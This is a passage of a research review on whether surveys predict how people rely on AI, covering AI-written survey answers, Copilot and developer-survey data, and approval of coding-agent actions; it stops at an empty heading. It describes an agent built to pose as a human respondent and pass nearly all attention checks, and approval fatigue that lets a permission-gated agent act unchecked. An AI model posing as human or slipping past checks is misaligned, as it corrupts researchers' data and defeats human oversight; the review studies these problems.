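Simple screening helps. In Mercer's survey, removing everyone who failed a trap question reduced yea-saying from 7 percent to 1 percent. *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples*, with 13,053 participants, found that two attention checks early in a survey improved the answers without making the samples less representative. Stricter screening is not always better, though. When Mercer kept only people whose names and addresses matched a voter file, yea-saying rose to 12 percent, because most of the people removed for declining to give their details were genuine respondents.

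### Answers written by AI

Attention checks catch careless people but not a good AI agent. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an agent that gives itself an age, income and education, remembers its earlier answers, and makes plausible typing mistakes. It passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 attention checks, answered comprehension questions about a vignette correctly, and never claimed an impossible experience, so trap questions like Pew's would not have caught it.

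AI agents can complete surveys, but this does not show that they are completing many of them. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish people who consult a chatbot from agents that work alone, and point out that an agent on a managed panel would also need a credible account history. Researchers have since measured both kinds of AI use on live platforms.

*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* gave detection tests to respondents on seven platforms. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, recorded typing and pasting in a survey about drones. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports a similar analysis of three studies on Prolific. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) had the most direct evidence. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly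 Concentrated*, they matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers to 712,930 study submissions.

| Source | What the researchers counted | Prolific | MTurk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues | Submissions that ChatGPT helped to answer | 1% | Not studied |
| *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* | Surveys flagged as an agent's work | 1% or less | 11–16% |
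| *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* | Respondents who failed AI-detection tests | 6% | About 40% |
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* | Participants who pasted or outsourced text | About 9% | Not studied |
| Xu and Malkin | Participants with AI-assisted written answers | Under 10% | Over 80% |

These rates differ partly because the researchers counted different things. The 6 percent also includes false alarms, since 2.4 percent of verified humans failed the same tests. If the tests catch every agent, the true rate of agents on Prolific would be (6 − 2.4)/(100 − 2.4), or about 4 percent.

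Many suspicious MTurk respondents are probably neither AI agents nor people using chatbots. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Leib Litman's team showed problematic MTurk respondents pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English. The respondents gave the Indian name 96 percent of the time, and video interviews confirmed that supposed bots were people.

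Several of these researchers have an interest in the answer. Litman cofounded CloudResearch. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific funded the ten-platform study, employs its lead author and built its agent detector. Westwood objects that outsiders cannot check the detector. Rothschild and colleagues object that Westwood has not released the agent's code. Two of those critics have worked for or advised Prolific.

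Sehgal and colleagues did not depend on such a detector, but their 1 percent figure could still be too low or too high for Prolific as a whole. It could be too low because they saw only ChatGPT use, and about three quarters of the workers also used another AI service more than once a month. It could be too high because they studied only weekly ChatGPT users, who are probably more likely than other workers to use AI in a study.

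Workers used AI for more than essays. In 55 percent of the AI-assisted submissions, they used it for attitudes, preferences or other personal answers, and in 53 percent for ratings, choices or exact answers. Vignette studies consist mostly of such questions, and Prolific's optional detector screens only open-ended ones. But 5 percent of the workers accounted for 64 percent of the assisted submissions, and excluding them would have lowered the share of assisted submissions from 1 percent to 0.4 percent.

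The same data also show that people report their own use of AI poorly. Sehgal and colleagues asked 2,500 Prolific workers whether they had ever used AI to help with a study, and 11 percent of those asked directly said yes. Among workers who shared their ChatGPT histories, 68 percent had done it. Embarrassment probably doesn't explain much of the gap, because a method that hides individual answers gave 14 percent. About 63 percent of the surveyed workers used ChatGPT weekly. If those weekly users resembled the workers who shared their histories, at least 0.63 × 68, or 43 percent, of the whole sample would have used AI in a study, about three times the 14 percent estimate.

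The workers who shared their histories had completed about 1,750 submissions each on average, so they may have had more opportunities to use ChatGPT than the people in the survey. People may also forget brief help or not count it, and 40% of the assisted submissions involved a single exchange with ChatGPT.

### Which way AI-written answers push the results

AI-written answers can shrink or inflate an effect, depending on how the AI responds to the difference between the versions:

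$$\text{observed effect} = (1 - q) \times \text{human effect} + q \times \text{AI effect}$$

Here *q* is the share of answers that come from AI. If the AI answers both versions alike, its answers show no effect, just as random clicks would. Sehgal and colleagues cite a simulation in which 10 percent of participants using AI reduced an effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations, exactly what the formula gives. Researchers would then need about 23 percent more participants to detect the smaller effect, since the required sample is multiplied by 1/0.9². *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* puts the increase at up to 30 percent.

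An AI that works out the hypothesis could do the opposite. Westwood gave the agent an experiment on whether people support a military strike less when the target is a democracy. The agent correctly identified the study's purpose in 85 percent of trials with a democratic target and 96 percent with an undemocratic one. Human participants often fail to guess a hypothesis and mostly don't act on it when they know it, but this may not be true of an AI.

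Sehgal and colleagues also cite a projection in which AI-assisted answers, at 4.4 percent of the total, inflated an effect by 2.3 percentage points. By the formula above, the effect among AI-assisted answers would have to exceed the human effect by 52 points (2.3/0.044). If 1 percent of answers were AI-assisted, the same gap would add only half a point, which would hardly matter for most vignette studies.

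Trust levels and group differences are harder to protect from AI-written answers. In studies that Xu and Malkin review, these answers were more positive and less varied than human ones. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, found that AI-generated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look almost unanimous. If a few workers report their own age and education but let a chatbot answer the other questions, a trust survey could overstate differences between groups, which careless clicking usually shrinks.

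### Online workers and the public

Even genuine, attentive participants can differ from the public. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) found opt-in samples about half as accurate as panels recruited by random sampling. Early MTurk samples leaned liberal and included very few older adults, according to *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation*.

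Many online participants have also taken part in an unusually large number of studies. Someone who has completed 1,750 studies may recognize an advice-taking experiment and expect the researchers to have made some of the AI's answers wrong on purpose. A clerk who starts using a new tool at work has no reason to suspect this. Experienced participants might therefore check the AI's answers more than the clerk would, but they might also have learned that copying the AI is the quickest way to finish.

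Treatment effects are less sensitive to these differences. Coppock and McClellan (2019), in *Validating the demographic, political, psychological, and experimental results*, repeated experiments on the online marketplace Lucid and found effects very similar to the originals. They add that this does not guarantee similar results in future studies. *Representativeness and response validity across nine opt-in online samples* found that people in every sample were more supportive of spending on "the poor" than on "welfare", but this effect differed by party, race and age only in the more representative samples.

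Researchers can correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to answers from underrepresented groups. In the nine-sample comparison, this weighting recovered the average effects, even on MTurk, but not the differences between groups. Online samples therefore predict the direction of a treatment's effect much better than they predict which people respond most.

This reassurance is only about whether surveys agree with each other, not whether they match behavior. Weighting has the same limitation, and it cannot correct for a missing group, because a sample with no radiologists, for example, has no radiologists' answers to weight.

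### Lay people and professionals

Raees and Papangelis found in their review that most experiments on appropriate reliance have used novices. An experiment by Logg and colleagues shows how misleading this can be. It gave 301 MTurk workers and 70 American national security professionals the same four tasks. Participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph and forecast three events: whether Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, whether a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack that year, and whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by July 2017. They then received advice, labeled as coming from either people or an algorithm, and could revise their answers.

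The MTurk workers gave more weight to advice when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm, while the professionals gave advice little weight with or without the label. Overall, the workers took more advice than the professionals by 0.60 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen worker would take more advice than a randomly chosen professional about two thirds of the time. Generalizing from the workers alone would have overestimated how much the professionals relied on advice and wrongly predicted that the algorithm label would affect them.

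The groups were about equally accurate with human advice, but the MTurk workers were more accurate with algorithmic advice. Logg and colleagues conclude that ignoring the algorithm cost the professionals accuracy. That conclusion is weaker than the result on advice-taking, because it rests on only three events. They scored forecasts with the Brier score, which for a yes/no event is

$$\text{Brier score} = 2\,(p - o)^2$$

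where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.5.

| Event | Advice | What happened | Brier score of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla deliveries | 20% | No | 0.08 |
| Sanctions over a cyberattack | 12% | Yes | 1.55 |
| Britain begins leaving the EU | 54% | Yes | 0.42 |

The average is 0.68, so copying the advice every time would have been worse than answering 50 percent every time. The professionals had good reason to use the Tesla advice and, in hindsight, to ignore the advice about sanctions. With a different set of events, discounting the advice might have helped them.

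The professionals and the MTurk workers differed in more than expertise. The professionals were older on average, 67 of the 70 were men, and they could win an iPad, while the MTurk workers could win $10. But professionals in other fields may also discount advice. Logg and colleagues cite an earlier study in which attorneys gave less weight to advice about verdicts than law students did.

Some findings may hold for both laypeople and professionals. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, laypeople and doctors switched to the AI's answer more often when they trusted it more, although the two groups did different tasks. A vignette study of laypeople could correctly identify what raises trust but still be wrong about how often doctors would defer to the AI.

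### Other countries and later years

Kaiser and colleagues found a preference for human decision-makers in all six countries they studied, but surveys may predict behavior better in some countries than in others. If employees overstate their independence more in one country than in another, comparing the two countries' answers will be misleading, as it was for junior and senior pharmacists in the earlier example. Some MTurk respondents also appear to misreport where they live, which makes online comparisons between countries even less reliable.

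Online platforms and their participants change over time. Peyton, Huber and Coppock (2022) describe evidence that an influx of new MTurk workers in March 2020 made samples less attentive but more representative of the American public. Participants' experience with AI has changed much more. ChatGPT had not been released when Logg and colleagues published their experiments in 2019, but about 63 percent of the Prolific workers in Sehgal's July 2026 survey used it at least weekly.

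The share of weekly chatbot users in a sample can change the level of reliance a survey measures. Suppose 50 percent of weekly users would choose an AI in a vignette, compared with 30 percent of everyone else. If a sample had no weekly users, 30 percent of participants would choose the AI. If 63 percent were weekly users, about 43 percent would, even though the rate within each group stayed the same.

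Experience may also change how people respond to the details in a vignette. In Kaiser's survey, a description of an algorithm's data mattered more to people whose past experience with algorithms had been good. But people who are more familiar with algorithms do not necessarily rely on them more. In the experiment with the security professionals, participants who said they were more certain what an algorithm is took less advice from either source.

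The studies described earlier do not settle whether aversion to AI is falling. Zehnle and colleagues' meta-analysis found that it shrank over the years, but the six-country survey found more of it than Sunstein and Reisch's earlier pilot did. Samples and scenarios also differed in both comparisons, so the results may not reflect time alone. To measure change, researchers would have to ask similar samples the same questions at regular intervals and separate frequent AI users from other participants.

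Data quality has been steadier than people's experience of AI. Yea-sayers made up 8 percent of Pew's opt-in sample in the 2023 study and 7 percent in the 2024 survey, and Sehgal and colleagues detected no increase in AI-assisted submissions over more than three years. An older sample may therefore be no worse in quality than a new one but describe people with much less experience of AI.

### Small experiments and closed data

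The behavioral studies one would use to check vignette studies also have problems. Collins (2025) read hundreds of experimental papers for *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research* and describes a field with weak theory, little preregistration and too few participants. Fewer than 10 percent of the papers had openly available data. When Collins emailed researchers for data and materials, about 20 percent sent what was needed within a day, and most of the rest never answered.

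These figures come from one reader, not a systematic audit, but other evidence is consistent with them. Collins notes that major conferences in the field encourage researchers to share materials but don't require it. Several experiments on trust and reliance are also very small, including Srinivasan and Thomason's, which had 20 doctors per condition.

Professionals are expensive to recruit, so experiments with the most realistic participants are often the least precise. An experiment with 20 people in each of two groups has only about a 10 percent chance of finding a statistically significant result if the true effect is 0.21 standard deviations, the average aversion to AI in Zehnle's meta-analysis. With groups this small, an estimate must reach about 0.64 to be significant, so any significant estimate would be at least three times the true effect. Researchers would need about 360 people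 per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

There are exceptions. Greiner and colleagues had almost 1,500 participants. Logg and colleagues preregistered nearly all their experiments and posted their data and materials online. Collins found that the researchers who shared their materials typically worked in economics, management and business schools.

Low power and selective publication complicate any test of whether vignettes predict reliance. Suppose a large vignette study finds that an explanation raises stated reliance by 0.2 standard deviations, and a small published experiment finds that it raises actual reliance by 0.7. The experiment may have overestimated the effect, rather than the vignette study underestimating it, because the experiment was too small for an estimate of 0.2 to be statistically significant.

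## What do people do with deployed AI, and did surveys foresee it?

Surveys have predicted fairly well how many people would start using an AI tool, but not how much they would use it or how closely they would check its work. The errors go in both directions. Australian public servants expected an AI assistant to help with far more of their work than it did, while software developers reported less trust in AI in a year when many more of them began using it.

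A direct test would describe an AI system to people, ask what they would do with it, then give them the system and log what they did, but hardly anyone has run one. In *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, Voncken (2025) compared survey answers with anonymized logs but did not link the two for any individual, so the comparison holds only for groups. Sehgal and colleagues compared Prolific workers' reports with ChatGPT histories but asked only about past use.

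### What staff expected and what they got

The closest thing to a before-and-after test is a 14-week trial in 2024 of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook. The Australian Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025) covers 218 staff. Participants estimated before the trial how much of their workload Copilot could support, and reported afterwards how much it had supported.

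| Share of workload | Expected before | Reported after |
|---|---|---|
| 0–25% | 6% | 59% |
| 25–50% | 75% | 38% |
| 50–75% | 15% | 2% |
| 75–100% | 4% | 1% |

Placing everyone at the midpoint of their category gives an average expectation of 42 percent of the workload and an average result of 24 percent. If the same people answered both surveys, at least 53 percent of them must have dropped into the lowest category.

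Much of this error was probably about the product, not the participants' own habits. Copilot performed worse than AI tools that staff had used elsewhere, partly because of the Treasury's security restrictions, and some people gave up on it. The wording also encouraged optimism, since a tool *could* support more tasks than people will actually use it for. The participants had also applied to join the trial, so they were probably keener than their colleagues.

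The figures after the trial are also self-reports, and they may be too high. Sixty-three percent of participants said Copilot had improved their work processes, but only 41 percent of managers did, although managers may not have noticed small time savings.

Opinions of Copilot declined much less than the workload estimates did. Before the trial, 46 percent agreed that it would improve the quality of their work, and 39 percent agreed afterwards. The share who disagreed rose from 10 to 25 percent. These opinions alone would not have shown how little people were using the tool.

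The Treasury trial was part of a larger one across the Australian government. According to the Digital Transformation Agency, 56 agencies received about 5,765 licenses. The technology news site The Decoder reports that 77 percent of participants were positive about Copilot and more than 80 percent wanted to keep it, but only a third used it daily. iTnews' *Gov Copilot trial unsettled by usage metrics and unmet expectations* reports that two-thirds used it a few times a week or less.

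Even these usage figures may be too high. They come from 811 people, about 14 percent of the number of licenses, and people who had abandoned Copilot had less reason to fill in a survey about it.

It can be reasonable to like a tool and seldom use it. Employees who say yes to keeping Copilot pay nothing for it, and the Treasury calculated that a mid-level officer would have to redirect only about 13 minutes a week to more valuable work to cover the license. Their approval is a reasonable judgment that the tool is worth having, but it poorly predicts how often they will use it.

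### Developers trusted AI less and used it more

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has surveyed developers about AI every year since 2023. The table combines figures from Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026) and The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* (2025).

| Year | Use AI tools | Use or plan to use them | Trust their accuracy | Favorable view |
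|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 44% | Not given | Not given | Over 70% |
| 2024 | 62% | 76% | 43% | 72% |
| 2025 | 79% | 84% | 33% | 60% |

Between 2024 and 2025, use rose by 17 points while trust fell by 10, so predicting the change in use from the change in trust would have got the direction wrong.

Stated plans predicted use much better. In 2024, 76 percent of developers used AI tools or planned to, and a year later 79 percent used them. The same was true of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own. In 2025, 31 percent of developers used agents and 38 percent did not plan to, so at most 62 percent used them or might start soon. By April 2026, 59 percent of developers in a smaller Stack Overflow poll used them.

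These matches are encouraging but loose. Our World in Data cautions that anyone can take the annual survey and that Stack Overflow promotes it mainly through its own channels, so the respondents are not a random sample or the same people each year. Developers were also answering about products they could already try, which is easier than judging an unfamiliar system from a vignette.

The surveys also predicted only adoption, which is a low bar. The 79 percent who used AI in 2025 includes 47 percent who used it daily, 18 percent weekly and 14 percent monthly or less. A plan to "use AI" doesn't indicate how often a developer will accept a wrong suggestion.

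Part of the fall in trust may come from the form of the question. Stack Overflow added a neutral option in 2025, which gave people who would previously have leaned toward trust somewhere else to go. In 2026 it replaced the answers altogether. According to Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), the 14,304 people who answered the trust question chose as follows:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
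| Trust AI when the output is easy to verify | 48% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16% |
| Trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 7% |

Stack Overflow's 2026 figure for trust in AI, 87 percent, is not comparable with its 2025 figure of 31 percent, though Stack Overflow calls the difference a huge increase. The 2026 figure counts every answer that includes some trust, and a developer who trusts AI only after checking it could easily have ticked "somewhat distrust" in 2025 without feeling any differently. Counting only people who trust AI for many tasks would give 23 percent for 2026, and counting only those who also trust it for important decisions would give 7 percent. Favorable views of AI in general, which Stack Overflow asks about separately,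 rose only from 60 to 62 percent.

The new answers are still more useful for forecasting than the old ones because they include the conditions under which developers trust AI. If developers trust AI mainly where they can check it or where little is at stake, we would expect them to use it for code they know well and avoid using it on systems that customers depend on, which is roughly what they report. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) lists generating code in familiar areas (67 percent) and debugging (61 percent) as the main uses, while only 20 percent use AI to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. However, stated trust and reported use come from the same questionnaire, which may inflate the agreement between them.

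### Averages of trust and use describe different people

Verasight's *How AI use is spreading while trust trails* (2026) found in a May 2026 poll of 1,519 American adults that 63 percent had used AI in the past month and 50 percent disagreed that technology companies can be trusted to develop it responsibly. These percentages don't show how many people did both, so they aren't enough to conclude that people generally rely on what they distrust.

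The two percentages alone cannot answer that, but they do set limits. If *u* is the percentage who use AI and *d* the percentage who distrust it, the percentage who do both must satisfy

$$u + d - 100 \;\leq\; \text{both} \;\leq\; \min(u, d)$$

whenever the left side is positive. For this poll the overlap is somewhere between 13 and 50 percent of adults. At the low end, distrustful people mostly stay away from AI, and a trust question would predict use quite well. At the high end, every distrustful person uses it.

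The two questions also concern different things, since someone can think that AI companies behave recklessly and that their chatbots give good recipes. An earlier poll comes closer to the trust this literature studies. Verasight's *How people are using AI while trust lags* reports that in April 2025 about 62 percent of 1,000 respondents trusted AI's accuracy only some of the time or never. About 61 percent used AI to get information on at least one listed topic, and 26 percent used it for health information. At least 23 percent must therefore have used AI for information despite limited trust in its accuracy.

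The meaning of "use" varies as much as that of "trust". In *Measuring trust in consumer AI use*, Wendy Smith of SurveyMonkey reports that one in three Americans use AI daily or weekly, about half the share who had used it in the past month in Verasight's poll. The gap between trust and use can therefore look large or small depending on which figure is quoted.

People who use AI more can report more trust in it than others do, even when average trust falls as use rises. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) found that, among university students, frequent users reported more trust than infrequent ones, even after the researchers accounted for familiarity with the technology and understanding of it. Developers showed a similar pattern in 2026, when 71 percent of daily users had a positive view of AI, compared with 62 percent of all respondents. Among developers overall, however, trust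 fell from 2024 to 2025 as use rose.

Use can rise while trust among users falls, because new users may trust AI less. Suppose 40 of 100 developers use AI and 70 percent of those users trust it. The next year 40 more start using it, perhaps because their colleagues have, and only 20 percent of the newcomers trust it. Trust among users falls from 70 percent to 45 percent, since (28 + 8)/80 = 0.45, although nobody has changed their mind. If people who don't use AI tend to skip questions about trusting it, newcomers like these could account for some of the fall in trust that Stack Overflow recorded.

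Comparisons between countries carry the same risk. Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* reports that 56 percent of developers in India trusted AI tools, compared with 31 percent in Italy. Even if Indian developers turned out to use AI more, this would not show that, within either country, developers who trust AI use it more than those who don't.

### Approving what an agent does

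AI coding agents give unusually detailed records of reliance because they often need the user's approval before they act. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads files freely but needs explicit approval to edit them or run commands, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026). Users can also turn on automatic approval.

Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, an article in a security newsletter, cites Anthropic's figure that users approve 93 percent of these requests. That sounds like rubber-stamping, but careful reviewers could produce the same figure if most requests are sound. Here is an invented set of 1,000 requests, of which 50 are bad:

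| | Bad requests rejected (of 50) | Good requests rejected (of 950) | Approval rate | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer who reads each request | 45 | 25 | 93% | 10% |
| Reviewer who rejects almost at random | 4 | 66 | 93% | 92% |

Two reviewers can have the same approval rate even if one accepts a tenth of the bad requests and the other accepts nearly all of them. Telling them apart requires knowing which requests were bad. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes a method called habituation testing. Testers send reviewers harmless but materially wrong proposals, which the system blocks before they take effect, and count how many the reviewers catch. The concern is approval fatigue, in which people who have approved hundreds of requests stop reading them. If that happens, an agent that officially needs permission is in practice acting on its own.

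According to The Decoder, Anthropic's records also show that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions behind them do so in more than 40 percent. Interruptions rose with experience as well, from about 5 to 9 percent of work steps. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent, with beginners vetting each step and experienced users letting it run and stepping in when something goes wrong.

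At least some of the rise could come from differences in who keeps using the product, rather than from users changing their habits. Suppose a fifth of users always approve automatically, the rest never do, and nobody changes. If the first group were about 2.7 times as likely to keep using the product for 750 sessions, they would make up 40 percent of the users who reached that point. Separating the two explanations requires records that follow the same users over time and account for those who drop out.

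*SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, provides evidence from outside the company. In its Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 3.5 to 5.2 percent of turns, and the agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3 percent. More often, users waited until the agent had finished and then told it what to correct. Even "vibe coders", who leave all the code-writing to the agent, did this at substantial rates.

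So people who approve nearly everything are not necessarily passive, but they may catch only the mistakes they can see. A program with a security hole usually appears to work, so it is less likely than a crash to prompt a complaint. Vibe-coded changes introduced security vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of code that people wrote alone, though some of that gap may reflect who vibe-codes and on what kind of project.

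The 2026 developer survey answers fit this broad behavior better than one might expect. Letting an agent edit code for ten minutes and then running the tests is consistent with trusting AI "when I can easily verify the output". But no answer option could have captured the rate of automatic approval, how much that rate would grow, or the share of flaws that easy verification misses.

### Ignoring good advice and skipping the sources

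People also turn down advice from systems that their owners consider clearly beneficial. About ten years ago, Airbnb introduced Smart Pricing, a tool that recommends a nightly rate. According to Smith School of Business' *Explaining Away AI Insights*, hosts often do not follow its recommendations. The evidence is practitioners' experience and complaints on Reddit, not platform records.

The same article describes an experiment that suggests why. Tracy Jenkin, Anton Ovchinnikov and colleagues had 363 business students play hosts who set a price and then received a recommendation from either a human or an AI. Every recommendation would have raised their expected revenue. Students advised to lower their price were significantly less likely to accept than students advised to raise it, probably because a lower price feels like a loss even when it makes a booking more likely. They were, if anything,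 somewhat more willing to follow the AI than the human.

A survey question about whether hosts would follow an algorithm's pricing advice doesn't separate these two situations. The result might be about right for a month when the tool mostly recommends increases, but far too high for a slow season. Aversion to algorithms wouldn't explain the resistance either, since students resisted the same message from a person.

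Habit and peers also influence workers on other platforms. Sunstein and Gaffe cite a 2023 study by Liu and colleagues, on how ride-hailing drivers choose where to go, as an example of both status quo bias and conformity with other drivers. A person reading a vignette has no usual route and no colleagues who do things differently.

People similarly value explanations and sources but often don't use them. Only half of the students in the pricing experiment asked for an explanation, and they asked an AI less often than they asked a human. In the 2026 developer survey, 93 percent said it mattered that AI answers cite their sources. But *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026) studied AI assistants that a company gave its staff for human resources questions, and found that 13 of 25 respondents never or rarely clicked the sources.

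Developers and office staff may well differ, and with 25 people the true share could plausibly be anywhere between a third and 70 percent. The two results are also compatible, because a citation can reassure people who assume someone could check it, even if they don't check it themselves. Designers would therefore be mistaken to take the 93 percent as evidence that users will verify answers.

Asking people directly about checking does not solve the problem. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 63 users of an AI system for literature reviews rated how far they trusted its summaries "without additional human checking", and about 35 percent chose one of the top two ratings. The researchers declined to conclude that these people would skip checks, partly because the system already had required checkpoints and respondents may have meant checking beyond those. Few vignette studies are this cautious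 about what their ratings mean.

### What changes between the answer and the use

Repeated experience is the most obvious thing that a vignette leaves out. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic, and over that time checking can come to seem pointless even to a careful person. Suppose a check takes time *c*, an uncaught error costs time *L* to repair, and the person believes that the next output is wrong with probability *p*. Checking is worthwhile only if

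$$p\,L > c$$

Someone who starts with no idea how often the system errs, and then sees *n* correct outputs in a row, can estimate *p* with a standard rule:

$$p = \frac{1}{n + 2}$$

If a check takes 30 seconds and a missed error wastes 20 minutes, checking saves time on average as long as *p*, the estimated chance of an error, exceeds 2.5 percent. The person will stop checking after 38 correct outputs.

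Users who stop checking after 38 correct outputs in a row may be stopping too early. If the system is wrong 5 percent of the time, checking is still worthwhile, but about one user in seven will see a run that long (0.95³⁸ ≈ 0.14). Once they stop checking, they no longer notice the less obvious errors that would change their minds. In a survey taken before any of them had used the system, all of them would sincerely say they intended to check.

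People do not necessarily stop using AI after seeing it make errors. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies of AI advice in risky situations. In the one experiment that deliberately introduced AI errors, by Klingbeil and colleagues, reliance fell less than trust ratings did. In another, by Fahnenstich and colleagues, describing a situation as riskier affected stated trust more than actual reliance. Six studies are few, and most did not measure behavior after an error. But like the developers' figures, these two suggest that attitudes worsen faster than use declines.

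Default settings affect how much people rely on AI. Claude Code asks for permission by default, so users have to opt out of reviewing its actions, and even experienced users still review them in over half of their sessions. If automatic approval were the default, the same people would probably review far less, because they would have to opt in to being interrupted. Vignettes normally present the options side by side and let the reader pick, so they can't show the effect of a default.

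Lack of time can lead people to accept a familiar tool's answers unchecked, but it can also keep them from adopting a new tool. Treasury staff, for example, struggled to fit learning Copilot into their workload. Availability alone can determine whether someone uses AI. A student interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* doubted AI's mathematics but said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option."

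An employer can both encourage and discourage use of its AI. One employee in the multinational company thought colleagues "innately trust" whatever the company provides, and so trusted its AI too much. Another described telling staff, "You can use AI, but the risk is on you," and wondered how anyone could make people use a tool on those terms. The company's implied endorsement discourages users from checking the assistant's answers, and the warning discourages cautious staff from using it at all. The staff most likely to notice a wrong answer about their leave or pay may therefore never use the assistant.

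## Which deployment and oversight decisions can survey findings guide?

Survey findings can guide decisions that depend on what people think, such as whether the public accepts a particular use of AI. They can also narrow a choice between designs and give a rough forecast of how many people will try a tool. They are little help in deciding how many outputs people should review, and they are not evidence that reviewers will catch errors.

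| Decision | What a survey can contribute | What else the decision needs |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an interface or disclosure | Which version people notice, understand and prefer | A test of what users do with each version, if over-reliance could cause harm |
| Forecasting uptake | How many people plan to try the tool | Usage logs from a pilot with randomly chosen staff |
| Judging public acceptance | The acceptance itself | A random sample of the public, plus a sample of the people affected |
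| Setting how many outputs to review | Very little | The share of wrong outputs that reviewers accept |
| Claiming that oversight catches errors | Whether reviewers know that they may over-rely | The same share, measured under a normal workload and again after launch |

### Choosing between designs

Vignettes are most useful in product design, where a team wants to compare ideas before building any. Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys*, tested 18 published guidelines for AI products, with a separate survey for each. Participants read about two fictional office products, one that followed the guideline and one that broke it. For the guideline "make clear what the system can do", the description of one presentation coach listed what it would comment on, such as speaking speed and filler words, while the other's said only that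 it would improve the user's style.

Half the participants read that both products worked well most of the time, and half read that they worked well only sometimes. Each participant rated both products on feelings, trust, usefulness and intention to use, then saw the two descriptions side by side, chose one and explained why.

Two of the surveys failed because participants didn't perceive the intended difference. In the other 16, 87 percent of 1,043 participants chose the product that followed the guideline. Li and colleagues paid about $5.20 per person, so all 1,300 responses cost roughly $6,800 before platform fees. Building the products would probably have cost far more.

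The written reasons were often more informative than the ratings. In the politeness survey, one writing assistant introduced its corrections with "Consider using" and the other with "You made a mistake". About a quarter of participants preferred the blunt version, and one wrote that its confidence "makes me trust it more than I trust myself", which a team worried about over-reliance would want to know.

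The method did worst on a disclosure that could strongly affect reliance. To test whether products should make clear how well they work, Li and colleagues changed "designs you might like" to "designs you will like". Of 60 attentive participants, 22 couldn't tell the two versions apart, and 20 more noticed the word but didn't take it as a sign of how well the product worked. Pilot tests with five people per version had not revealed the problem. Users of a real product might overlook the word too, but the survey can't show whether the wording would lead anyone to check more.

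Li and colleagues also conclude that reading about a product's errors doesn't replace the frustration of experiencing them. Participants noticed how well the products were said to work, but these descriptions changed the effect of following a guideline in only three of the 16 surveys.

Survey preferences for explanations need similar caution. All but one of 65 participants preferred the product that offered explanations, although the vignette never showed one. Li and colleagues warn that users may trust a system just because an explanation is available.

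The 87 percent figure may also overstate how much users would care, because few users see two versions side by side. A team also can't rank the guidelines by their scores, because each survey described a different product or feature. Li and colleagues excluded high-stakes products, such as medical ones, because they argued that experts should evaluate those.

Choosing the version of an AI system with the highest trust rating can be a mistake when errors have serious consequences. In *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), about 300 online participants played staff in a university support office and judged whether 15 students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI gave them advice, which was wrong for four of the students. Some participants saw the advice immediately, while others had to record their own answer first. Half of each group also saw explanations.

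| Version | Average trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Advice first, no explanation | 3.25 |
| Advice first, with explanation | 3.09 |
| Own answer first, no explanation | 3.20 |
| Own answer first, with explanation | 3.34 |

A team that based its choice on trust ratings would choose the last version, but answering first raised the odds of accepting wrong advice by about 58 percent, with or without explanations. Explanations changed the trust ratings but had no detectable effect on over-reliance.

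Vignettes are a good way to discard designs that people overlook, misunderstand or dislike. A team building an AI presentation coach could reasonably stop there, since a bad choice does little harm. A team building a tool that helps to allocate student support should also test how the remaining designs affect what users do.

### Forecasting uptake

The developer surveys suggest that asking future users whether they plan to try a tool gives a reasonable first estimate of how many will. The Australian Treasury's trial showed that it is a poor basis for estimating savings.

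An organization can reduce the risk of buying too many licenses by buying in stages. If 800 of 1,000 employees say they would use an assistant, the employer could license it for 200 randomly chosen people, wait two or three months until the novelty has worn off, and count weekly users in the logs. If 90 of the 200 still use it weekly, the estimate for the whole staff is 450, not 800. Licensing the first 200 volunteers instead would probably make the estimate too high.

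### Judging public acceptance

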